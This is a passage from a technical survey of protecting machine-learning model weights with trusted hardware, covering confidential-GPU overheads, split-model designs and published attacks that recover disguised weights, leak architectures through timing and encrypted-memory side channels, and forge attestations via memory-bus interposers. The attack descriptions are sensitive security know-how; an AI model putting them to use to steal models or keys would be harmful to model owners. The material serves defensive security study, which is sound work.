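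Wang and colleagues report losses of 17.7% and 21.1%, which differ from the table's figures because they divide by the speed of the protected run. The table, like the other studies, divides by the speed of the unprotected run. In their tests, users also waited longer for the first token, by 22% with Mistral and 28% with Qwen3. The protected Qwen3 server reached its limit of 0.84 requests per second with 32 requests in progress, while the unprotected server reached 1.01 with 40. Wang and colleagues advise operators to reserve 15% to 25% more capacity as a starting point.

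They did not look for the cause of the slowdown, so it is hard to say why their H100 lost two to three times as much as the one on Azure. The B200 results suggest that software could account for much of the difference. On that server, the loss ranged from too small to measure reliably to more than a third, depending on the software and settings.

### Where the remaining cost arises

The GPU's calculations run at almost full speed in confidential mode. The delays arise where data or commands enter and leave the chip.

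Some of the slowdown comes from sending commands to the GPU. A language model produces each token by running a long series of small programs on the GPU, and the CPU has to launch them. In confidential mode, each launch goes through an encrypted channel and takes about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5. Asad and Grunseid tested Qwen3.5-9B with vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, on one B200 GPU with a batch of 8. vLLM made about 185 launches per step. At 12 extra microseconds each, these should add 2.2 milliseconds, which is close to the measured increase from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds per step. Throughput fell by a third.

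The remedy is to record the whole series of launches once and replay it with a single command. In a synthetic test with no serving software, this cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%. The simple multiplication explains only about 60% of the 141% slowdown, so launches are probably not the only cause, even though replaying them with one command removed nearly all of it.

Copying data between the GPU and the CPU also slows the model down. After each step, the GPU sends the new token back to the CPU. Serving software normally hides this delay by starting the next step during the copy. In confidential mode, the copy has to pass through the encrypted staging buffer, and standard software waits for it to finish. With Qwen3-8B and 64 simultaneous requests, the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%, and output fell from 11,137 tokens per second to 6,805. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a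 separate thread so the GPU could keep working. After this and a few smaller changes, the slowdown with a 72-billion-weight model was within measurement noise in most tests and 6.5% in the worst.

Bulk transfers are slow too, because a single CPU core does the encryption for each GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second in one test and 3.5 GB per second in another, compared with 51.6 without protection. Loading 100 GB of weights would take between 10 and 29 seconds instead of 2. This delay occurs once, when the model starts, unless the model is too big for the GPU's memory and parts of it have to be loaded repeatedly.

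A newer standard would let a GPU reach the confidential virtual machine's memory without a staging buffer. Intel and AMD have designed versions of it, but *EnclaveX* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's confidential GPUs do not support them yet. It also found that on an H200, a later Hopper chip, the penalty shrinks as batches and prompts grow, because the fixed delays make up a smaller share of the total time.

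### Models spread over several GPUs

The largest language models need several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over a fast connection called NVLink. On the H100 this connection is unprotected, so confidential traffic between GPUs has to go through the host. Connections between separate confidential machines are even slower. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 GB per second, compared with 40 GB per second without protection.

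Blackwell encrypts NVLink, which Asad and Grunseid found reduces its bandwidth by roughly 10% to 18% and makes small messages take about four times as long. The effect on users depends on how the operator divides the model. In tensor parallelism, every GPU holds a slice of each layer, so the GPUs must combine their partial results at every layer. With MiniMax-M2.7, a model of 229 billion weights, using four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss to 1.5% and kept 94% of the speed, because fewer GPUs took part in each exchange.

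The loss also shrinks as answers get longer. The GPUs process the whole prompt at once, which requires large data exchanges that encryption delays. They then write the answer token by token, with small exchanges that hardly slow them down. For prompts of 1,024 tokens on eight GPUs, the loss was 14.4% with answers of 256 tokens and 1.1% with answers of 2,048. These figures come from single runs and can vary by about two points, but the trend was steady across the lengths in between. A service that classifies documents or gives one-line replies should therefore expect a larger loss than one that writes long texts.

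Training involves heavy exchanges throughout. On eight B200s, confidential mode slowed training by 11% to 13% for two models of about 40 billion weights, and by 24% when one of them used a more compact number format. The compact format speeds up the calculations, so the exchanges take up a larger share of the time. These figures exclude the time for attestation and for starting the virtual machine, which Asad and Grunseid did not measure.

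### Which thefts this prevents

Unless the hardware is compromised, a curious cloud operator sees the model file, memory and traffic only in encrypted form, but can still count requests and measure how long they take. An intruder who takes over the provider's operating system or hypervisor sees the same. An intruder who breaks into the operating system inside a confidential virtual machine can read all the data available to the model, because that system is on the trusted side. The protection also covers only the copy in the TEE. A TEE on the serving machines would not have helped Fireworks AI's customers if the weights that intruders reached on its development machines were stored there in readable form.

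Tampering becomes hard to hide, because altered weights no longer match their tag, and altering the program changes its measurement, so the key server withholds the key. The attacker who overwrote four weights on a virtual iPhone could not have reached them while the model was running if it had been inside a TEE. An operator could still restore an older version of the encrypted file, which has its own valid tag, so the enclave should also check the version. Kiri and colleagues also have the device sign a proof that links each result to the program and model that produced it, so malware on the device cannot pass off an invented result as the model's.

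A model delivered to a customer's device is encrypted, and the key goes only to a TEE that has passed attestation. This would stop the simplest kind of theft, unpacking an app and copying out the model. But the device needs a TEE with enough memory and speed for the whole model, and phones rarely offer that to app developers. Many proposals for phones and other small devices therefore put only part of the model in the TEE and run the rest on an ordinary processor.

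## Splitting a model between trusted hardware and an ordinary GPU

Partitioned inference splits a model between a TEE and an ordinary processor, usually a GPU, which the attacker can inspect. Neural networks do nearly all their arithmetic in linear layers, which multiply activations by tables of weights. The non-linear steps in between, such as replacing negative values with zero, take about 1.5% of the computation, according to *No Privacy Left Outside*. A slow TEE can therefore handle those steps while the GPU does the multiplications. But the GPU needs weights for the multiplications, and the weights are what an attacker wants to steal.

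### Slalom: hidden inputs, visible weights

Slalom, the 2018 system by Tramèr and Boneh, keeps a customer's data secret from the machine that runs the model. For each linear layer with input h and weights W, it works as follows:

1. The TEE rounds h to whole numbers, adds a list of random numbers r, and keeps only the remainders after division by a large prime p.
2. The GPU multiplies the masked input by the weights and returns (h + r)W.
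3. The TEE subtracts rW, which it or the model's provider computed beforehand, and is left with hW.

Suppose p is 101, h is (3, 5), and W has the rows (2, 1) and (4, 3), so hW is (26, 18). If r is (60, 99), the GPU receives (63, 3) and returns (37, 72). The TEE subtracts rW, which is (11, 54), and gets (26, 18). Each r is equally likely, so the masked input could have come from any h, and the GPU's owner learns nothing about h from it. This holds only if the TEE uses a fresh r every time.

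The GPU's owner could also return a wrong answer. To detect this, Slalom uses a method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. The TEE picks a secret random list s, computes Ws in advance, and checks whether the answer multiplied by s equals h multiplied by Ws. With s = (7, 10), Ws is (24, 58), and both products are 362. If the GPU had changed the answer to (27, 18), the first product would be 369. A wrong answer passes with probability at most 1 in p. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the GPU does a million multiplications and the check needs only 2,000.

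Slalom doesn't hide the weights W, which sit in the GPU's memory in readable form. It suits a customer who doesn't trust a server with private data. A developer who ships a model to a phone instead needs to hide the weights from the phone's owner, who supplies the inputs. Later designs that hide the weights still use Slalom's masks because, as *Amulet* notes, someone who sees a layer's true inputs and outputs can solve linear equations for its weights.

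### Five ways to divide a model

Most designs that do try to protect the weights follow one of five patterns. The table names a system for each and lists the settings used in the main comparison.

| Part kept in the TEE | System | Setting tested |
|---|---|---|
| Deep layers, near the output | DarkneTZ | the last layer |
| Shallow layers, near the input | Serdab | the first four layers |
| Large weights | Magnitude | the 1% of weights with the largest absolute values |
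| Random middle layers | SOTER | 20% of the layers |
| Non-linear layers, with the other weights disguised | ShadowNet | all steps that replace negatives with zero |

DarkneTZ and Serdab leave the remaining layers on the GPU with their trained weights unchanged. SOTER multiplies each exposed layer by a secret number μ, and the TEE divides the result by μ. ShadowNet exposes every linear layer but transforms and shuffles its filters, then undoes the changes in the TEE.

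### What the exposed part gives away

All five designs rely on the assumption that the exposed part is of little use without the rest. Ziqi Zhang and seven colleagues tested that assumption in *No Privacy Left Outside*, presented at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They used the image classifiers AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the ten-class photograph collection STL10, and the face collection UTKFace.

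Their attacker starts from a public model with the same architecture, already trained on general photographs. The attacker copies in whatever weights the GPU exposes, keeps the public weights for the rest, and trains the combined model on a few of the protected model's answers. Many developers build their models from the same public ones, so the public weights are often a good substitute for the hidden ones.

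The table shows how accurate the resulting surrogates were. The last column is the ratio of each surrogate's accuracy to that of a surrogate made when the TEE held the whole model, averaged over all twelve combinations of classifier and dataset.

| Protection | ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.63% | 4.28 |
| DarkneTZ | 70.11% | 3.92 |
| Serdab | 78.01% | 4.03 |
| Magnitude | 74.84% | 3.91 |
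| SOTER | 79.28% | 3.76 |
| ShadowNet | 78.51% | 4.28 |
| Whole model in the TEE | 15.41% | 1.00 |

So a thief gained nearly as much from models protected by the five designs as from unprotected ones. ShadowNet's printed average of 4.28 seems to be a mistake, since its twelve individual results average 3.98, which is still close to the unprotected figure. The researchers recovered 95% of ShadowNet's disguised weights. The designs did better in a few cases. With AlexNet on STL10, for example, the surrogate reached only 35.98% accuracy under ShadowNet, compared with 76.55% with no protection.

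The researchers also used the surrogates to guess which pictures the owner had trained on. Random guessing would be right half the time. The attack was 1.16 times as accurate as random guessing against SOTER, and 1.39 times as accurate against both ShadowNet and an unprotected model.

In the comparison with full shielding, the researchers let the attacker see only the predicted label, without probabilities, and send fewer queries than 1% of the number of training examples. For CIFAR-100, that means fewer than 500 labelled pictures, or about five for each of the 100 classes. A surrogate trained on so few pictures will be poor with or without hardware protection. The 15.41% therefore shows how much the exposed weights help an attacker with few queries, but it doesn't show that full shielding stops an attacker who can send many.

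Putting more of the model in the TEE protects it better, but an owner cannot tell in advance how much is enough. The deep-layer design had to run all of AlexNet's arithmetic in the TEE to match the protection of full shielding on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but only 39% on STL10 and UTKFace. On average, the four designs with an adjustable share needed between 82% and 95% of the arithmetic in the TEE, which leaves little for the GPU to speed up.

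### TEESlice: private slices on a public backbone

Zhang and his colleagues blame the order of work. Owners train a model on private data first and divide it afterwards, by which time the private data have influenced every weight. Their own design, TEESlice, divides the model before training:

1. The owner takes a public model, in their tests a ResNet18, and leaves its weights unchanged. This is the backbone.
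2. The owner adds small private layers, called slices, that carry signals between nearby backbone layers. Each slice is 18 times smaller than the backbone layer it feeds into.
3. The owner trains only the slices on the private data and repeatedly removes the least important ones, as long as accuracy stays within 1% of the original model's.
4. The GPU runs the backbone's linear layers, while the TEE runs the slices and the non-linear steps.

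The weights on the GPU are now public, so only the traffic between the GPU and the TEE still needs to be hidden, and Slalom's masks and checks do that.

Surrogates of models protected by TEESlice were on average 1.23 times as accurate as those made under full shielding, and attempts to guess which pictures were used in training did no better than chance. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, however, the ratio was 2.1, with the surrogate reaching 30.87% accuracy instead of 14.62%. Further tests with up to 30,000 queries found no statistically significant difference between TEESlice and full shielding. The two were therefore about equally safe in these tests, though both could still be vulnerable to that many queries.

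With TEESlice, the TEE did 4.95% of the arithmetic on average. Accuracy depended on how well the backbone suited the task. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 79.94% to 76.79% for ResNet18 but rose from 56.46% to 61.96% for AlexNet, whose replacement was a larger network. An owner can't simply convert a finished model, because the private knowledge has to go into the slices from the start. TEESlice also needs a public model good enough to build on.

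### Disguised weights in language models

Developers often make a proprietary language model by fine-tuning a public one, so they could use private slices too. Most recent designs instead disguise all the weights and let the GPU multiply by the disguised version. The TEE must be able to undo the disguise with little computation. If the owner mixed all the columns of a weight table with a dense secret matrix, the TEE would need another large multiplication to recover the output, so using the GPU would save it no work. Designers therefore multiplied each column by a secret number and shuffled the columns.

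Neither change alters a column's direction. Suppose a public model has the column (3, 4), fine-tuning changes it to (3.1, 3.9), and the owner doubles that to (6.2, 7.8). The disguised column still points in almost the same direction as the public one, with a cosine similarity of 0.9996 (1 means identical directions). In a layer with hundreds of columns, an attacker can use this similarity to match each disguised column to its public one. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) credits this finding to *Game of Arrows* (Pengli Wang and colleagues, 2025), which also presented a defense called ArrowCloak.

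ArrowCloak turns each column wᵢ in a new direction by adding a multiple of a secret column v:

w′ᵢ = pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are secret numbers that differ from column to column. The owner then shuffles the columns. For an input X, the GPU returns pᵢXwᵢ + qᵢXv. The TEE computes Xv once for the whole layer, subtracts qᵢXv from each result, divides by pᵢ and restores the original column order. For BERT-base, a small language model, this takes about 0.2% of the arithmetic needed to run the protected layers inside the TEE.

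Using the same v for every column keeps the overhead low, but it is also the design's weakness. The added parts all lie along one line, so together they form a rank-one matrix. In any direction perpendicular to v, ArrowCloak adds nothing, and the disguised column is still pᵢ times the original. BERT-base's columns have at least 768 entries, so at least 767 dimensions still show the original similarity to the public model. The line is also easy to find, because the columns vary far more along it than in any other direction. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, it becomes easier to find as a layer gets wider. In the layers they measured, their estimate of its direction was never off by more than 0.032 degrees.

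ArrowCloak came with an argument that recovering the weights would be as hard as Learning with Errors, a problem that underlies much modern cryptography. In that problem, someone must find a secret list s from a random table A and the values As + e, where e is a list of small random errors and all arithmetic keeps only remainders. Liu and colleagues find three faults in the argument:

- It rewrites ArrowCloak in the form of Learning with Errors. A proof would have to show that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve Learning with Errors, since an easy problem can be written to look like a hard one.
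- It multiplies each table by a large number before rounding. The product of two tables then contains that number twice and the other terms contain it once, so the equation no longer holds.
- Learning with Errors requires the table and the errors to be independent, but in ArrowCloak both depend on the private weights.

In tests on six combinations of model and task, Liu and colleagues recovered between 99.92% and 100% of the hidden column order without querying the protected model. The rebuilt classifiers matched the originals' answers on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs. The attack on BERT-base took under 12 seconds, even though the model's weights met every condition that ArrowCloak's argument sets for the errors.

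The attack requires the exact public model the owner started from. When the researchers used a separately trained GPT-2 instead, they recovered only 0.09% of the order, and the rebuilt model was right 51.83% of the time on a task with two possible answers. An owner who trains from scratch is therefore safe from this method. The tested models were small by current standards, but there is no apparent mathematical reason why size would protect larger ones.

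The obvious fix is to use more secret columns, so that the masks span more dimensions. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT-base. The table shows how often the rebuilt model agreed with the original, and how much arithmetic the TEE needed to compute the corrections compared with running the protected layers itself.

| Secret columns | Agreement | TEE arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.54% | 0.2% |
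| 64 | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.05% | 100% |

With 512 secret columns, the rebuilt model agrees with the original about half the time, but the TEE does as much arithmetic as it would without the GPU. Even then, an attacker could still recover 99.98% of the column order.

### Masks made from stored noise

Many of these designs also mask the activations, as Slalom does, which requires computing mW for each fresh mask m. In Llama-3 8B, a language model with eight billion weights, doing this in the TEE takes more than 70 milliseconds per layer, or over two seconds per generated token, according to *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026).

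The shortcut is to store K random lists n₁ to n_K together with their products n₁W to n_KW. For each new mask, the TEE draws random coefficients αᵢ and computes

m = α₁n₁ + … + α_Kn_K

Applying the same coefficients to the stored products gives mW. With K = 10, this takes 0.23 milliseconds per layer and reduces the memory needed from 224 MB to 0.7 MB. In a full run on SGX, the wait for the first token fell from 187 seconds to 3.61 seconds.

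But these masks can no longer take every value. Suppose the TEE stores one list, (1, 2, 0), and the activation is (5, 1, 4). Adding any multiple of the list leaves the third number at 4, and twice the first number minus the second at 9. For example, adding three times the list gives (8, 7, 4), and 2×8 − 7 is still 9. K stored lists can hide only K dimensions. The masked activations in Llama-3 8B have 14,336 dimensions, so ten lists leave 14,326 unprotected. The masks always cover the same dimensions, so an observer can also work out which ones they are.

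Saini and colleagues tested the consequences on their own simulation of TransLinkGuard, a design that shuffles a language model's weights and masks its activations. They recovered the secrets of one layer in about 6 minutes for Llama-3 8B and 101 minutes for a model with 405 billion weights. The rebuilt Llama model scored 82.34% on a set of school mathematics problems, the same as the original. Unlike the attack on ArrowCloak, this one doesn't need a public model, so training a model from scratch doesn't prevent it.

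The simulation used stored noise because Saini and colleagues consider fresh noise too slow for a practical system. Their result therefore applies to TransLinkGuard with stored noise, not to a version that generates fresh noise each time. Storing more lists of noise only delays the attack in proportion to K, and a TEE with 128 MB of memory has room for at most 56 lists per layer. Combining a random selection of the lists each time doesn't help either.

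SOTER's check for wrong answers has the same weakness. Its TEE hides test inputs among the real ones and compares the GPU's answers with known results. SOTER builds every test input from the same ten stored ones, so they all lie in one ten-dimensional subspace. An attacker who knows that subspace can answer the tests correctly and tamper with everything else.

An owner could instead prepare single-use masks while the device is idle, as Slalom allows. Based on the dimensions Saini and colleagues give, Llama-3 8B would need about 2.4 MB of masks per token, or 2.4 GB for a thousand tokens, just for the one multiplication per layer that TransLinkGuard masks. This approach would also still require computing the product of each mask and the weights.

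### Two newer disguises

*Amulet* avoids undoing the disguise after every layer. It replaces the first layer's weights W₁ with Q₀⁻¹W₁Q₁ and the second layer's weights W₂ with Q₁⁻¹W₂Q₂, where the Qs are dense random matrices. An input masked as XQ₀ leaves the first layer as XW₁Q₁, because Q₀ and Q₀⁻¹ cancel. The second layer cancels Q₁ in the same way, so the TEE only has to mask the model's input and unmask its final output, with no dense matrix multiplications in between. Unlike ArrowCloak's disguise, the dense matrices leave no single shared direction.

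Non-linear steps, such as replacing negatives with zero, are harder because they give the wrong result on mixed numbers. Amulet first converts the mixture into a shuffled list of the true values multiplied by random positive numbers. Multiplying by a positive number doesn't change a value's sign, so the GPU can apply the step and then restore the mixture. Amulet needs new random matrices for every run, and preparing them took 0.7 seconds for the smallest GPT-2 model. It also enlarges the stored model, by 32% for ResNet-18 and by 204% for ResNet-152.

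The paper includes a proof that the disguised weights reveal nothing about the originals. The proof treats each layer separately and assumes that the random matrices are independent, but in the attention blocks of language models, several tables share the same random matrices. Amulet disguises one table, V, as N⁻¹VS and another, O, as S⁻¹ON. Multiplying the two gives N⁻¹(VO)N, which has the same eigenvalues (numbers that characterise a matrix) as VO, whatever N is. These eigenvalues are far from enough to rebuild the weights, but they do reveal something about them, so the proof does not cover a whole language model. ArrowCloak also failed because of what its columns revealed jointly.

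Zheng, Li and Ding (2026), in *MirageNet*, propose a disguise for image models. They split each filter Wᵢ into a combination of shared random filters and a remainder Bᵢ:

Wᵢ = Bᵢ + α₁P₁ + … + α_KP_K

The GPU applies the remainders, the shared filters and some decoys in shuffled order. The TEE stores the coefficients and the order, and uses them to combine the results. To save work, the owner uses the same coefficients for every filter in a layer, and so subtracts the same combination of shared filters from each. The difference between two remainders, B₁ − B₂, therefore equals the difference between the original filters, W₁ − W₂. Zheng and colleagues mention rescaling the remainders, which would break this equality, but their published algorithm doesn't include that step.

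The paper reports that surrogates built with the exposed weights reached only 0.56 times the accuracy of those built without any access to the weights. But a thief can ignore the exposed weights, so a ratio below 1 means that the attack used them badly, not that the design protects better than full shielding. The paper is an early draft. Its method covers only convolutional networks, and it leaves attention blocks for future work.

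### What splitting costs in speed

The table compares several designs with an unprotected GPU. The measurements come from different machines and models, so only large differences mean much.

| Design | Model | Times slower than an unprotected GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Slalom | ResNet-18 | 14 |
| TEESlice | AlexNet, ResNet18, VGG16 | 1.4–12 |
| TransLinkGuard with stored noise | Llama-3 8B | 13 |
| Amulet | 12 models, up to the largest GPT-2 | 2.8–4.8 |

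TEESlice processed 41 to 86 images per second on a desktop computer with SGX, on average 18 times as many as with the whole model in the enclave. The GPU accounted for under 3% of the running time, the slices for 40%, moving data in and out of the enclave for 36%, and the non-linear steps for 21%. A faster GPU would therefore make little difference, but entering the enclave less often would save time. Amulet gains speed by entering the TEE only twice per run, and it was 1.5 to 3 times faster than earlier partitioned designs on the same laptop.

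Even Amulet is slower than a confidential GPU, which took about 1.6 times as long as an unprotected GPU in the worst measurement from the previous section. An owner who can rent a confidential GPU has little reason to split a model.

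## Side-channel and physical attacks on trusted hardware

Keeping the whole model in a TEE avoids handing disguised weights to an exposed GPU, but someone else still controls the machine the TEE runs on. That person can't read the weights directly but can use side channels, because how long the program takes, which parts of memory it uses and what encrypted data it writes all depend partly on the model.

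### What isolation leaves visible

A layer with more weights takes longer to compute, so an ordinary customer can learn a little about a model by timing its answers. An attacker who controls the operating system can get much finer timings by repeatedly interrupting the enclave and recording the time between interruptions.

The operating system also allocates memory in blocks called pages, so whoever controls it can see which page a program is using, though not the contents. If a program looks up a table entry whose position depends on a secret, the page it uses can reveal the secret. *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that most neural networks carry out the same operations in the same order whatever their weights are. Timing and access patterns therefore tend to reveal a network's architecture more than its weights.

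Encrypted memory leaks in a different way. Many server TEEs encrypt a value v stored at address a as

c = P(v ⊕ m) ⊕ m, where m = T(a)

P is the encryption function with its secret key, T turns the address into a mask m, and ⊕ combines two strings of bits. The formula uses no randomness or counter, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can't decrypt the ciphertext but can tell whether the value has changed.

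If a program writes a neuron's output to the same address four times in a row, and the values are 0, 0, 0.7 and 0, the observer sees four ciphertexts of the form A, A, B, A. Numbers with many decimal places rarely repeat exactly, but networks that replace negative values with zero produce many zeros, so A probably encrypts zero. The observer can then infer when the neuron's sum was negative, which depends on the weights.

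Chip makers accepted memory encryption that doesn't vary with each write so that they could protect more memory. Intel's early SGX did vary it, which required extra storage and work for every block. That was feasible for at most 512 MB of protected memory, but server chips now protect up to a terabyte. The server versions also dropped the safeguards against someone altering encrypted memory or restoring old contents. *Shadows in Cipher Spaces* (Peng, Li and Zhang) lists ciphertext replacement, ciphertext replay and side channels among the attacks that flaws in memory encryption have allowed.

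### Timing a network one instruction at a time

*DNN Latency Sequencing* (Park, Kong and colleagues, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026) uses timing to identify the architecture of networks running in SGX. Their machine was a desktop computer with an Intel Core i7-10700 processor. The attacker controls the operating system and can make the model process inputs, but doesn't need physical access. The attacker also knows which open-source library the developer used and has a copy of the program that runs in the enclave.

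The attack interrupts the enclave after roughly every instruction and records how long each one took. A single timing is of little use because most instructions take about the same time, but a run of several hundred is more distinctive. Park and colleagues collected such runs from 300 networks of their own and trained a classifier to match each run to the library function that produced it. The order of the functions reveals each layer's type, and the number of times a loop repeats reveals its size. For example, the code that adds a constant to each of a layer's outputs repeats once per output, so three repeats mean three outputs.

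In tests on 100 randomly generated networks for each of three libraries, the method always found the right number of layers. The table shows the share of architectural details it identified correctly.

| Library | Average | Worst network |
|---|---|---|
| Darknet | 97.3% | 75.0% |
| TensorFlow Lite | 96.4% | 68.2% |
| ONNX Runtime | 93.6% | 65.5% |

These networks were small image classifiers that Park and colleagues generated by the same rules as the ones they had trained the method on, which made the test easier than a real attack. LeNet and VGG-7, two standard designs that did not follow those rules, are a better check. The method identified every layer type correctly in both, but it got details wrong in two layers of LeNet, which has five main layers, and chose one wrong activation function in the seven-layer VGG-7.

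The attack recovers the architecture but not the weights, so it does little harm to the many owners who use a published architecture. An owner who spent heavily on finding a better one loses that investment. Knowing the architecture also helps with later attacks. Adversarial examples made on a network with the recovered architecture fooled LeNet 57.8% of the time, compared with at most 34.0% for examples made on other architectures. For VGG-7 the figures were 83.4% and 46.3%.

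Other researchers have interrupted programs in the same way on AMD SEV, Arm TrustZone and Intel TDX, so Park and colleagues expect their method to work on those systems too. They tested it only on SGX and did not test it on language models, which execute far more instructions per answer.

### Weights from encrypted memory traffic

Yuan and colleagues targeted the weights of models running under AMD SEV, the family that includes SEV-SNP. Their attacker controls the hypervisor and can read the encrypted memory. The attacker knows what kind of input the model takes and whether it performs classification or regression, but doesn't query the model or need to know its architecture.

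Yuan and colleagues looked for any set of weights that would do the same job as the victim's, because recovering every weight exactly would be hopeless. The repeated ciphertexts carry only part of the information, and a few wrong weights among millions can ruin a network. They trained many small classifiers on their own data and recorded which memory writes repeated while each one ran. They then trained a network, HyperTheft, to turn such a record into weights for a working classifier. For CIFAR-10, they set aside two classes for the victim and trained HyperTheft on the 28 possible pairs of the other eight. In the attack, they fed it a record from the victim and obtained a surrogate model.

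| Task | Victim's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 2 classes | 94–98% | 84–97% |
| Chest X-rays, 2 classes | 90–95% | 83–89% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 classes | 90–95% | 77–88% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 90–95% | 68–85% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes, 21 surrogates voting | 90–95% | 91–94% |

The paper's headline range is 77% to 97%, which excludes its weakest ten-class result, 68% to 73%, from a surrogate with five layers. Voting helped a great deal, and the attacker can generate all 21 versions from the same records.

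Most of these results come from simulated records. The tool that tracks individual memory writes didn't work with AMD's current firmware, so Yuan and colleagues simulated it in software for every network except the Vision Transformer, a larger image model. For that one they used a coarser tool, put only the model's attention layers in the TEE, and left the rest public. So they never attacked a complete network on real AMD hardware. They report that the simulated records matched real ones for programs that both tools could handle, and that the attack still worked when 63 of every 64 writes were missing.

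A thief can also start from HyperTheft's weights when copying a model through its answers. To match the victim model's accuracy on the two-class CIFAR-10 task, a thief starting from scratch needed at least 80% as many labelled pictures as the owner had used for training. Starting from HyperTheft's weights reduced this to about 15%.

### TEE.fail and forged attestations

A processor can block a hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, but someone who can open the machine can read it from the wires. In autumn 2025, two groups of researchers did this with an interposer, a small circuit placed between the memory and the processor. Slashdot's *Intel and AMD Trusted Enclaves, a Foundation For Network Security* reports that their attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, broke SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Both worked only with DDR4, an older type of memory.

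Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail on 28 October 2025. It extended the approach to DDR5 memory, which the latest server chips use. Earlier work had estimated that the equipment for such an attack cost about 170,000 dollars. In *Poster*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe building theirs for under 1,000 dollars from second-hand parts, with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The attacker also needs control of the operating system to route the data of interest past the interposer.

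On fifth-generation Intel Xeon processors, the researchers targeted the enclave that certifies attestations. When signing, the enclave repeatedly looks up entries in a small table, in an order that depends on a secret number. Each entry has its own recognisable ciphertext, so the researchers could see the order on the wires and work out the signing key from it. The machine was fully updated and had Intel's highest trust status.

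The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as having extracted attestation keys "in some cases", which were Intel's. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys that an application was using inside a confidential virtual machine. This breaks the promised secrecy but doesn't let the attacker forge AMD's attestations. The application's code was written to take the same time whatever the key, but this standard precaution doesn't stop attacks that use repeated ciphertext.

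An attacker with an Intel attestation key can sign a statement that any program is running in SGX or TDX when it is running without protection. This also undermines NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, because their protection depends on a confidential virtual machine on the processor. Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's attestation and presented a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. They passed NVIDIA's checks while running workloads, including the front end of a language model, without any TEE.

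TEE.fail doesn't demonstrate model theft, but its attack on attestation would need only one more step to steal a model. An owner's key server would accept the CPU and GPU attestations as valid and send the key that decrypts the weights to an unprotected machine. The thief wouldn't have to break into the GPU or extract the weights from memory traffic. Extracting them that way would be much harder, because the interposer, the device that records the traffic, covers one memory channel and the Xeon servers have at least sixteen.

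A thief can also send the forged statement from any computer. With a key from a different Xeon, the thief can pose as an owner's rented server even if that server sits untouched in a guarded building. A key server that accepts every genuine Intel processor can't distinguish the thief's computer from the rented server.

### Connections that end at the wrong machine

The thief still has to get the key server to connect to the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden on this problem in attested TLS, which adds attestation to the usual method of encrypting internet connections. In a diversion attack, the client checks the attestation of a legitimate server but ends up encrypting its data to a compromised one.

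Designers try to prevent this by tying the attestation to the connection, for instance through a public key. The researchers tested seven ways of doing so, and none stopped the attack. The attack works because an attestation identifies software but not the location of the machine running it. Affected systems include Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp, and Contrast, a product of the German company Edgeless Systems. For a model owner, the diverted data could be the model key.

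### Are physical attacks out of scope?

In its response, *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says the research doesn't change its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations for the same reason.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, argues that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to protect against. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, notes that the products come with assurances that data stay secret even if the server's operating system is completely compromised. Strictly, TEE.fail doesn't contradict that assurance, because it requires physical access to the server. But many customers buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the company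 running the server, and that company has physical access to it.

The strength of the vendors' reply depends on where the model runs, and it is strongest for a large cloud provider's data centre. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes Google's sites as having armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control. An outsider is very unlikely to reach a server there and fit an interposer. An insider might manage it, in about 15 minutes according to the post, but several people would probably notice. An intruder who gets in over the network can't fit one.

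The same post describes a less conspicuous attack that an insider could use. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it tables describing the hardware. These can contain small programs, which the virtual machine's operating system runs with access to the machine's private memory. The attack that exploits them is called BadAML, and Edgeless Systems reproduced it on AMD's SEV-SNP. It requires no physical access, so the vendors' reply doesn't cover it. An owner can guard against it by making sure the attestation covers those tables. According to the post, Google's attestation doesn't cover them in a form that customers can verify.

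An owner who relies on a data centre's physical security also has to know that the model is running there. According to the post, Microsoft's Azure signs a statement that a confidential virtual machine is running in its cloud. Google does this for a more restricted service that runs containers, but not for its ordinary confidential virtual machines. Someone could start Google's published firmware on a machine at home and get an attestation that looks just like one from Google's data centre.

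The reply is much weaker for small hosting companies and for networks that let anyone contribute a server. Some of these networks assumed that trusted hardware made it unnecessary to know the operator, so they admitted any machine with a valid attestation. TEE.fail showed that this assumption was wrong.

Trusted hardware is weakest when the model runs on the customer's own equipment, such as a server that a software company installs in a customer's office. The customer has the machine, controls its operating system and can work on it for months without anyone noticing. A threat model that excludes physical attacks therefore leaves out the most likely thief in this setting. TEE.fail doesn't transfer directly to phones, whose hardware is different, but a phone's owner also has the device in hand and plenty of time to attack it. The instruction-timing attack doesn't require opening the case.

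### What has been fixed

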